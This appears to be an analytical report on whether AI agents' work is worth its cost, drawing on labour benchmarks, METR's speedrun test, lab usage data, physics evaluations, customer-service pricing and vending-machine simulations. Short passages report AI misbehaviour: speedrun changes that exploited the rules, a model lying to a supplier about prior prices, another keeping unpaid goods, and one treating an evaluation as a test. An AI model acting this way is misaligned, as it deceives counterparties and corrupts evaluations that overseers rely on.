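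Suppose a buyer has ten projects priced at $600 each, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt completes one of them. Autoflation includes the cost of nine professionals and one attempt, or $5,450, which is 9% less than the original $6,000. But the buyer pays for all ten attempts and the nine professionals, or $5,900, and saves less than 2%. If checking each attempt costs $10, the total is $6,000, the same as hiring professionals for every project.

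Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* puts autoflation at 4% by October 2025, a saving of about $5,800 on the whole bundle. Mazeika and colleagues give an average cost of $2.34 per attempt, so running all six agents on all 240 projects would have cost about $3,400. Checking each result once for 11.4 minutes, at the professionals' rate of about $22 an hour, would have added another $6,000. A buyer who tried every agent on every project and checked every result would therefore have lost about $3,600.

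### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus had the best automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which lists no newer models. Models released since July probably score higher.

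Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this figure covers only the 218 projects that judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents more resources. In 2025, most agents worked under a $30 spending cap, and sessions in Scale AI's scaffold ended after an hour by default. In 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a much higher cap. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the spending cap was reached. Nobody has published scores for the 2025 models in the new setup, so the effect of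 better models can't be separated from the effect of more resources.

In the newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026), Clark finds it increasingly hard to reconcile this kind of progress with an unchanged economy. But a higher automation rate is an improvement for a buyer only if spending per project hasn't risen faster.

### The ratio in 2025

In the 2025 results, the six agents earned $5,768 in 1,440 attempts, or about $4 per attempt. Actual spending on inference averaged $2.34 per attempt, so the agents earned roughly 1.7 times their inference cost. If every agent cost the same to run, this ratio would be 3.1 for Manus and 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

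One check at the professionals' hourly rate costs about $4, more than the computing. Including this cost lowers the average ratio to 0.6 and Manus's to 1.1. Checking was unusually quick because many results had obvious faults, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as agents improve.

### The ratio from the 2026 spending caps

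The July update gives the spending caps, $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, but not average spending. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that agents spent the full amount and that the projects they completed were typical in price.

| Model | Automation rate | Cap | Expected value at $600 | Ratio at $600 | Ratio at the $200 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
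| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first assumption makes the ratios too low. The Center for AI Safety set the caps high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects, so average spending must have been below the caps. The error could be large, since the average attempt in 2025 cost less than a twelfth of the $30 cap. Calculating from that cap would have given Manus a ratio of 0.24 instead of 3.1.

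The assumption about price may make these estimates too high. In 2025, the projects that agents completed were worth about $231 on average, which is much closer to the median than to the mean. A few expensive projects could also change the result substantially. Completing the $22,500 project would add about $94 to an agent's average value per attempt, as much as everything else in the Fable 5 estimate. Data on dollars earned would settle the question, but the July update doesn't report it.

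If completed projects did have typical prices, the figures in the $600 column are minimum ratios. Opus 4.8 at least broke even on computing, while Fable 5 did so only if it spent less than $95 per project on average. To match Manus's ratio of 3.1, Fable 5 would have had to spend an average of about $31 or less per project. The ratio may therefore have fallen while the best automation rate rose sixfold.

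The most capable model doesn't necessarily have the best ratio. Fable 5 completed 1.9 times as many projects as Opus 4.8, so it was better value only if it cost less than 1.9 times as much to run. Its spending cap was three times as high, but its price per token was only about twice as high, so the two models' ratios could be close. At the $600 price, Fable 5's extra successes were worth about $45 per project attempted, so paying the full $100 more for each attempt would not have been worthwhile.

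The ranking of the other two models is less certain. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Careful checking would reduce all these ratios. If a review cost $86, as in GDPval, Opus 4.8's ratio at its cap would fall from 1.0 to about 0.4.

### When an AI does the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project in suitable applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass threshold so that its results matched human judgments of four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models whose work it had not judged before.

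| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

With these rates, the cap-based ratio at the $600 price would rise from 0.75 to 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and from 1.0 to 2.3 for Opus 4.8. Both models are at or below break-even, but they would appear to produce work worth about twice what they cost.

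The automated judge failed because checking a project requires many of the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the model to notice the difference, and current agents are weak at operating the software needed to do that.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help in choosing between models. But it would be misleading for tracking a ratio over time. It was accurate on the older models and scored the newer ones far too high, so its errors would look like a sudden acceleration. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the human-judged rate rose about 2.5-fold, while the automated one rose about sixfold.

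### Longer projects are not harder for agents

In METR's software tests, agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed increases. Agents still fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, yet they can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons from the index's results.

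This changes which projects are worth giving to an agent. With a fixed cap and a constant success rate, the ratio rises in proportion to the project's price, and longer projects usually have higher prices (the correlation between price and hours is 0.785 on logarithmic scales). If Opus 4.8 spent $50, the ratio would be 0.33 on a $200 project and 3.3 on a $2,000 one. The break-even price is the cost-of-pass, which at the caps is $600 for Opus 4.8, $800 for GPT-5.5 and about $950 for Fable 5. More than half the projects in the index cost less than $600.

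However, the evidence for a constant success rate is weak, because even Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, and splitting them by length leaves few in each group. Agents may also spend more on long projects, which would make the ratio rise more slowly than the price.

### Whether the professional's price is the right comparison

The index compares agents with professionals whose work was good enough to include, but a client who hires a freelancer may not get work that good. In *Tendem* (2025), the data company Toloka had freelancers on Upwork do 94 small tasks, such as compiling contact lists and writing market reports. Human judges who didn't know who had done the work rated only 53% of the freelancers' work good enough to deliver without changes, compared with 40% for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent on the same tasks.

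If a client has to pay for unusable work, the human price of one good result is higher than the fee. At a 53% success rate, it is nearly twice the fee, which would almost double the agent's ratio. This correction is probably too large for the Remote Labor Index, because Toloka generally hired the cheapest acceptable bidder and the tasks cost only about $50 each.

Toloka was testing its own service, in which an agent does much of the work and a human expert checks and repairs it. The service produced good results on 74.5% of tasks. Its median cost per task was $32, against $50 for freelancers. But a few tasks needed a great deal of expert help, which raised its mean cost to $69, against $48 for freelancers. A buyer with many tasks pays about the mean cost per task. Dividing each mean by its success rate gives about $93 per good result with the service and $90 with freelancers. Adding people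 made the agent's work much more reliable but eliminated its cost advantage over freelancers.

Past prices may also overstate what small projects would sell for today. In early 2026, Upwork told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The median project in the index is well within that range. The average value of Upwork's generative AI and creative contracts also fell by 13% in a year, while their number rose by 90%. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects, so a single price correction would not suit the whole index.

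## Research work: AI research and scientific calculations

AI research matters more for feedback loops than other kinds of work because it produces better or cheaper AI, which developers can use for more research. If an agent finds a cheaper way to train models, its developer can train a stronger model for the same money, and that model may find further improvements. An animation made for a client does not feed back into AI development in this way. Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

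Research is also harder to price than office work or freelance projects. Nobody sells training improvements individually, and their value to a developer depends little on what the people who found them were paid. A change that makes training 1% cheaper saves $1,000 on a $100,000 training run and $10 million on a $1 billion one. The simplest solution is to value an agent's progress at what people would charge to make the same progress, though a developer that can't hire enough good researchers may reasonably pay more.

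### Agents and people on the same budget

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for research called the expenditure horizon. Time horizons suit tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but much of AI research consists of improving a number, such as training time, which has no natural pass mark. METR therefore compares the improvement an agent achieves with what people would achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal.

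The measure assumes that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because they find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas. Let *a*(*E*) be the percentage improvement after spending *E* on the agent, and let *k* be the cost of a 1% improvement when people do the work. People with a budget of *E* achieve an improvement of *E*/*k* percent, so the expenditure horizon *X* is the budget at which:

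*a*(*X*) = *X*/*k*

The same quantities give a value-to-cost ratio at any budget:

ratio = *k* · *a*(*E*)/*E*

At the expenditure horizon, this ratio is 1. Suppose people charge $2,500 per 1% improvement, and an agent achieves 0.8% for $500 and 1.2% for $3,000. The ratio is 4 at the smaller budget and 1 at the larger one, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. But a buyer would do better to stop the agent at $500, when it has done $2,000 worth of work, and pay people for the remaining improvement. METR also defines a cost saving, measured at the point where another dollar spent on a person or on the agent brings the same improvement. This saving is usually smaller than the horizon.

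METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

To estimate what people charge, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled the results up by a factor of 1.58 because the model had underestimated the hours for the contributors' six records. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

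METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a training-time record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. The budget covered both tokens and the chips for experiments. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one. To remove this effect, METR took every solution that appeared to make progress and reran it at least 40 times.

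### What the agents achieved

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but none of it held up, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the table shows the two best. The ratios in the last two rows assume that each run cost the full $10,000 and that people charge $2,500 per 1%.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
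|---|---|---|
| Improvement that held up | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon at $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| At $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| At $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the improvement fit to adopt | about 60% | about 50% |
| Ratio for the whole run | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Ratio for the part fit to adopt | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. For Opus 4.8, raising that estimate tenfold lengthens the horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest estimate GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The improvement itself is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how long people took.

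The contest's maintainer judged which changes were fit to adopt. The best one reorganised how GPT-5.5's program loaded its data, for an improvement of about 0.4%. Other changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its program, mostly by repeatedly adjusting a few settings, and the maintainer expected such adjustments to be of little use for training other models.

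Research also requires computing for experiments, a cost that hardly matters in office work. This computing made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Opus 4.8's whole run cost more than twice what people would have charged, but if tokens accounted for the other 10% to 30% of the cost, its inference-only ratio was between 1.3 and 3.8. The two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, which would add less than a tenth to the cost of their labour. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

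METR thinks that its scaffold wasted money on experiments, but that a cheaper one would not have raised the largest improvement much. The results have other limits too:

- METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent may do better than either.
- Some earlier records already included improvements by agents, which left fewer for the tested agents to find.
- A developer may have trained its model on this very contest. When METR started some runs from a 2024 record, the models reproduced later records that they probably remembered, so METR left those runs out.
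- The contest trains a tiny model and has a score that anyone can check in two minutes. An idea for training a leading model may need millions of dollars of computing to test.

The expenditure horizon also stops working once agents improve enough to stay ahead of people at every budget, because the two curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. By many definitions, AI research would then be automated. Stronger models have replaced both models in the table since July, so their horizons are best read as a mid-2026 baseline.

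### OpenAI's spending on its own agents

METR's test covers one small problem. For AI research as a whole, the most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which tracks how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives figures up to mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a second report from November.

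| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent runtime per person per workday, in 8-hour workdays | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (October) |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

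The first two rows measure input, so an agent that works overnight on a hopeless idea adds to both spending and runtime, as GPT-5 would have done in METR's test. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects.

Spending at list prices can rise without any increase in work. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, used these list-price values, and the fourfold rise from August to October fits that pace. But if the median researcher switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September, the 2.5-fold difference in price per token would explain most of the rise. OpenAI also runs the models on its own computing capacity, so its true cost may be well below the list price.

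The cost per agent-hour at OpenAI was at least $38 in August. A tenth of its researchers used more than $7,000 a day that month, and another four tenths used more than $600, so the average was at least $940, which is then divided by the 3.1 workdays of runtime. Using the median researcher's $600 instead would give about $24 per agent-hour. That is too low because the runtime figure is the organisation's total runtime divided by its total human labour, and a few heavy users account for much of the total runtime. By October, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

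OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what the agents were worth to them. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If each person costs $1,200 a day (METR's $150 an hour), a team of ten would give up four people, who cost $4,800 a day. If the remaining six each used $2,400 worth of agents a day, the bill would be $14,400, for a value-to-cost ratio of about 0.33. The ratio would reach 1 if a researcher cost $3,600 a day (about $900,000 a year), or if OpenAI's own cost of computing were a third of its list prices.

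This estimate is only as reliable as the survey behind it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's first developer trial also showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates come closer to measuring output than spending does. Suppose a researcher would need three hours for a task, at $150 an hour, and needs half an hour to check an agent's attempt. Doing the task without the agent costs $450, and checking the attempt costs $75. At March's success rate of 23%, an attempt would save money only if the computing cost less than about $29. At October's 46%, the limit would be $132. Doubling the success rate raised the amount worth spending on an attempt more than fourfold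 because the cost of the check stayed the same.

The average covers tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. For tasks of the same three-hour length, it would be worth spending at most about $280 on an attempt at monitoring and $38 on an attempt at writing this code.

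Some of the improvement since March may come from how researchers use the agents. The mix of tasks changed over the period, and as people learn what agents do well, they will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge whether a task succeeded, and its September analysis left out cases where the classifier was unsure.

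Success often required human help as well. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At $150 an hour, 20 minutes of a person's help during a six-hour task would add $50 to the cost of the work, which may be more than the cost of the computing.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had grown a great deal since 2025. Researchers could therefore have run more experiments without help from agents. The drop in requests for technical help is a better sign of saved labour. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

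The agents' contribution to ideas is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment, and when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. If agents start to supply such ideas regularly, their value could rise far more than one would expect from their success rates on delegated tasks.

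### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, but Claude itself provides some of the underlying ratings.

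METR instead looked at results, and in November estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't measure cost, so the acceleration could have been cheap or enormously expensive.

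Counts of code are a weaker guide to research output. Anthropic reported that one of its models had increased the amount of code its staff merged about eightfold. A commenter on an analysis by the METR researcher Kwa pointed out that other work can limit such gains. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase suggests that either other work limits output less than this or much of the extra code adds little.

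Pricing the code at the hours people would have needed to write it can also exaggerate its value. Epoch AI had language models estimate these hours for 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

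### Scientific calculations

The ratio is much higher when a researcher can hand over a precise question with a single right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert in the right field could solve a typical one in about a day or less. In one problem, the agent has to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, solve them numerically and report a time. One of the paper's authors needed about a day, and the researchers estimate that other qualified experts would need several days.

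GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, got 49 of the 50 answers right for $116.28, or $2.37 per right answer. The table values each answer at $600, a full day's work at $75 an hour. The full-cost ratio also includes the cost of an hour of checking by a physicist at the same wage.

| Model | Right answers | Cost per right answer | Inference-only ratio | Full-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
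| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.37 | 253 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $5.23 | 115 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $2.79 | 215 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $1.39 | 433 | 4.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $14.84 | 40 | 3.1 |

DeepSeek's model has the highest inference-only ratio, although it got almost half of the answers wrong. When the cost of checking the answers is included, Astra is the best value. At $150 an hour, Astra's inference-only ratio would double to about 506, but its full-cost ratio would hardly change because checking would also cost more.

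These ratios are too high if the typical problem takes an expert less than a day. At half a day, Astra's ratios would fall to 126 and 3.8. The ratios are too low for a physicist who must first learn a neighbouring field. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per problem, but chance can't change the results much, since the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is roughly 89% to 100%.

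The experts also made mistakes. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. A correct human answer therefore costs somewhat more than assumed in the table.

### Why the ratio does not carry over to open-ended research

The ratio of 253 applies only to the last stage of a research project, the calculation. A physicist first has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated, and the experts had already done this for every problem in the test. If calculations take 50 hours of a 200-hour project, agents that did them perfectly and for free would cut the project's labour by only a quarter.

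The experts also contributed problems they could spare. Chandra and colleagues advised them to publish important results instead, and some problems came from notes the experts had never bothered to publish. A day of an expert's pay, $600, is a fair estimate of what each answer would cost to produce, but few buyers would have paid that much for one.

In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents have poor judgment in open-ended work. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, but current agents seldom do this well. When agents are asked to propose new problems, they tend to focus on details that people find dull. The researchers have not measured these weaknesses and acknowledge that other physicists may have had different experiences.

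A correct number doesn't guarantee a correct argument either. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, therefore separates two kinds of problem. In 63 problems, the agent must derive a published result, and in 43 it must work out what follows when the theory's conditions change. The agents' remaining failures included missing steps in the argument and errors in algebra.

Agents have gone further in mathematics, where they have solved important open problems. These problems suit agents unusually well because the question is already precise and a computer can check a formal proof. Proofs that are not fully formal still need careful checking. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

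Epoch AI found the same division in its own work. For a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, its staff gave agents realistic tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by their usual standards. The agents did well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, so they could not take over all of the work. METR's contest falls between the two kinds of work because it has an exact score but the agent decides what to try. The best agent's work there was worth about 40 cents for each dollar spent on a $10,000 run.

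## What buyers pay and what suppliers earn

Most of the ratios so far depend on an estimate of what the work is worth, what the computing costs, or both. Sales, company budgets and suppliers' accounts offer a check on these estimates because they record money that changed hands.

### Customer service sold by the resolved case

Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone, costs $0.99 for each case it resolves and nothing for the others, according to CostBench's *All Intercom Fin Plans & Pricing*. Sacra's *Netomi Must Prove Superior ROI* reports that Fin resolves almost 2 million queries a week and has annual revenue above $100 million. At $0.99 each, 2 million resolved queries a week would bring in about $103 million a year, so customers seem to pay close to the list price on average.

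Resolution rates are harder to confirm. Intercom, which developed Fin, gave an average of 67% in March 2026. Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of Intercom in September, gives 76%. Digital Applied (2026), which cited the same 76% in June, notes that this is the vendor's own figure and that its method is not public. The rate had been rising by about one point a month, so a nine-point rise in three months is surprising. Intercom was also changing its measure of success from "resolutions" to "outcomes", which may explain part of the increase.

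Sacra puts the cost of AI support at about 10% of the cost of human support. At Fin's price, this implies that a case handled by a person costs about $10, which gives the buyer a value-to-cost ratio of 10. The 10% is a rough figure for the whole market. A company whose staff resolve cases for $5 each would have a ratio of 5.

Several adjustments lower the ratio:

- **Software fees.** Macha, a competitor, calculates a monthly bill of $2,830 for 2,000 resolved cases and ten staff accounts. Charging the whole bill to the agent lowers the ratio from 10 to 7, though the staff would need some software anyway.
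- **Easier cases.** If the cases Fin resolves would take a person half as long as the average case, the ratio falls from 10 to 5.
- **False resolutions.** If a fifth of the billed cases come back to a person, the ratio is still 8. But the saving disappears if each of those cases also does about $35 of damage, for example by losing a customer.

The seller has a different ratio because it pays for computing on every conversation but earns money only on resolved ones. At a 76% resolution rate, it earns an average of $0.75 per conversation. If the computing cost 10 cents per conversation, the seller's ratio would be 7.5. Multiplying this by the buyer's 10 gives 75, the inference-only ratio with the work valued at human cost. If competition halved the price, the buyer's ratio would double, the seller's would halve, and their product would still be 75. A change in either party's ratio may therefore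 reflect a change in bargaining power rather than in what the agent can do.

### Agents that run a business

When an agent runs a whole business, profit is a more direct measure of its value. Andon Labs, which tests agents this way, installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Anthropic calls the experiment Project Vend. By August 2025, there were seven such machines at various companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs for physical help such as restocking.

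Results from the simulated version are easier to compare across models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

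The table uses results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), averaged over six runs. The ratio is the gain over the initial $500 divided by the computing cost.

| Model | Final balance | Computing cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | 18 |

Sol's ratio is seven times Astra's, but Astra leaves the owner with about $380 more after paying for computing. That difference is well within the margin of error on Astra's balance (about $1,070), so either could be the better choice. The computing costs leave out discounts for cached input, so all three ratios are too low.

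None of the models comes close to the most the business could earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its results. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on other tests, came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated the task as a possible test, recalled details from the benchmark's paper, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

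Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that could be costly in a real business. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 took about a fifth off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Competition lowered profits, and Sol's average balance fell to $10,530 when it ran machines at the same location as Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

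Results from real businesses are much worse. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it. The owners of a San Francisco shop gave an agent $100,000 and a three-year lease. The agent forecast a profit within three months, but the founders said this was unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

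In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own business ideas and try to make money from real customers. Eight of the businesses it lists made 11 sales in total and lost a combined $1,142. Four had no sales, so their ratio could not be above zero at any token price. The benchmark is new and some of these businesses may still find customers, but a ratio of 134 in a simulation does not show what an agent would earn from a real business.

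### Company budgets

Most companies buy tokens instead of results, and in 2026 many spent far more than they had planned. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes individual users with monthly bills above $150,000, enough to pay nearly eight full-time engineers at $120 an hour, in addition to the Nvidia team whose computing cost more than its staff. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar* (Dobson, 2026). Spending data in Fortune (2026) show that the effective price US businesses pay per token was falling fast, so higher prices were not the main cause of the overspending.

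Part of the growth came from companies rewarding staff for using AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta based performance reviews partly on AI use, and a leaderboard tracked the token use of 85,000 employees. According to Dobson, those employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, with mostly cached input, that would cost roughly $100 million, or about $1,200 per employee. David Kryscynski, a professor of strategy at Rutgers University, told Dobson that companies can see the cost of tokens but not the return, so they reward what they can measure.

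Soon afterwards, Meta shut down the leaderboard because of waste, a Microsoft division ordered an end to its Claude Code licences by the end of June, and Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, a tool used up to Uber's cap has to save 12.5 hours a month, or about 8% of working time, to cover its cost. At that level of spending, the 18% time saving among returning developers in METR's second trial would be worth 2.3 times the tool's cost, and the 4% saving among new participants would be worth 0.5 times the cost.

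An executive at another company told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, that its token spending had grown from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and that it did not want people to stop. George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, claims in the same article that "humans are cheaper than software". He blames unclear instructions, which lead agents to use tokens correcting their own work. If he is right, the ratio of the work's value to its computing cost depends on the company's management as well as on the model.

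### What willingness to pay shows

A payment shows that the buyer expected the work to be worth at least its price, but not how much more it was worth or whether the buyer was right. The evidence is strongest when the person who pays also sees the result and can decide whether to buy again, as when a support manager pays for resolved cases. It is weaker when an engineer spends an employer's money and earns credit for using tokens.

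Repeat purchases are better evidence of value than a first-year budget. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. So large an increase would be hard to explain if most of them found the work worthless. But some of the increase came in the months when companies were rewarding consumption, and some companies were still experimenting.

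Spending cuts are also ambiguous evidence of what agents' work is worth. Uber's cap suggests that managers doubted the value of the most expensive use, but it is weak evidence about the average value. An engineer's first $500 of tokens could be worth ten times its cost and the last $500 almost nothing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A cheaper model may still have a high ratio of value to cost on those tasks.

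To resolve this, a study would have to measure a company's output as well as its spending, and companies have published much more about their spending. Uber's chief operating officer said it was highly ambiguous whether spending more on tokens led to tangible results. The accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but a process can finish sooner without using less labour.

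Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. The tests measured the quality of the output but not its dollar value. A company could estimate that value by randomly assigning different token budgets to similar teams and comparing how much acceptable work each team finished.

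### Anthropic's accounts

The ratios in earlier sections mostly use list prices. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how these prices compare with the actual cost of computing. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 2 November for its planned share sale, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

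The next table shows Anthropic's revenue divided by its spending on computing and infrastructure. The figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, except for first- and second-quarter spending, which is calculated from Sacra's other figures.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue divided by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 |
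| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

Anthropic's computing spending includes training and research, so it is more than the computing cost of serving customers. That cost would be 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter if all the computing had served customers, and 29 cents if half had. Even at the higher figure, the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the costs of serving customers) would be 42% if there were no other serving costs. The same calculation gives 52% for the second quarter. PitchBook (2026) had estimated 44% for that quarter before the filing, an estimate that now looks too low unless Anthropic had large serving costs besides computing.

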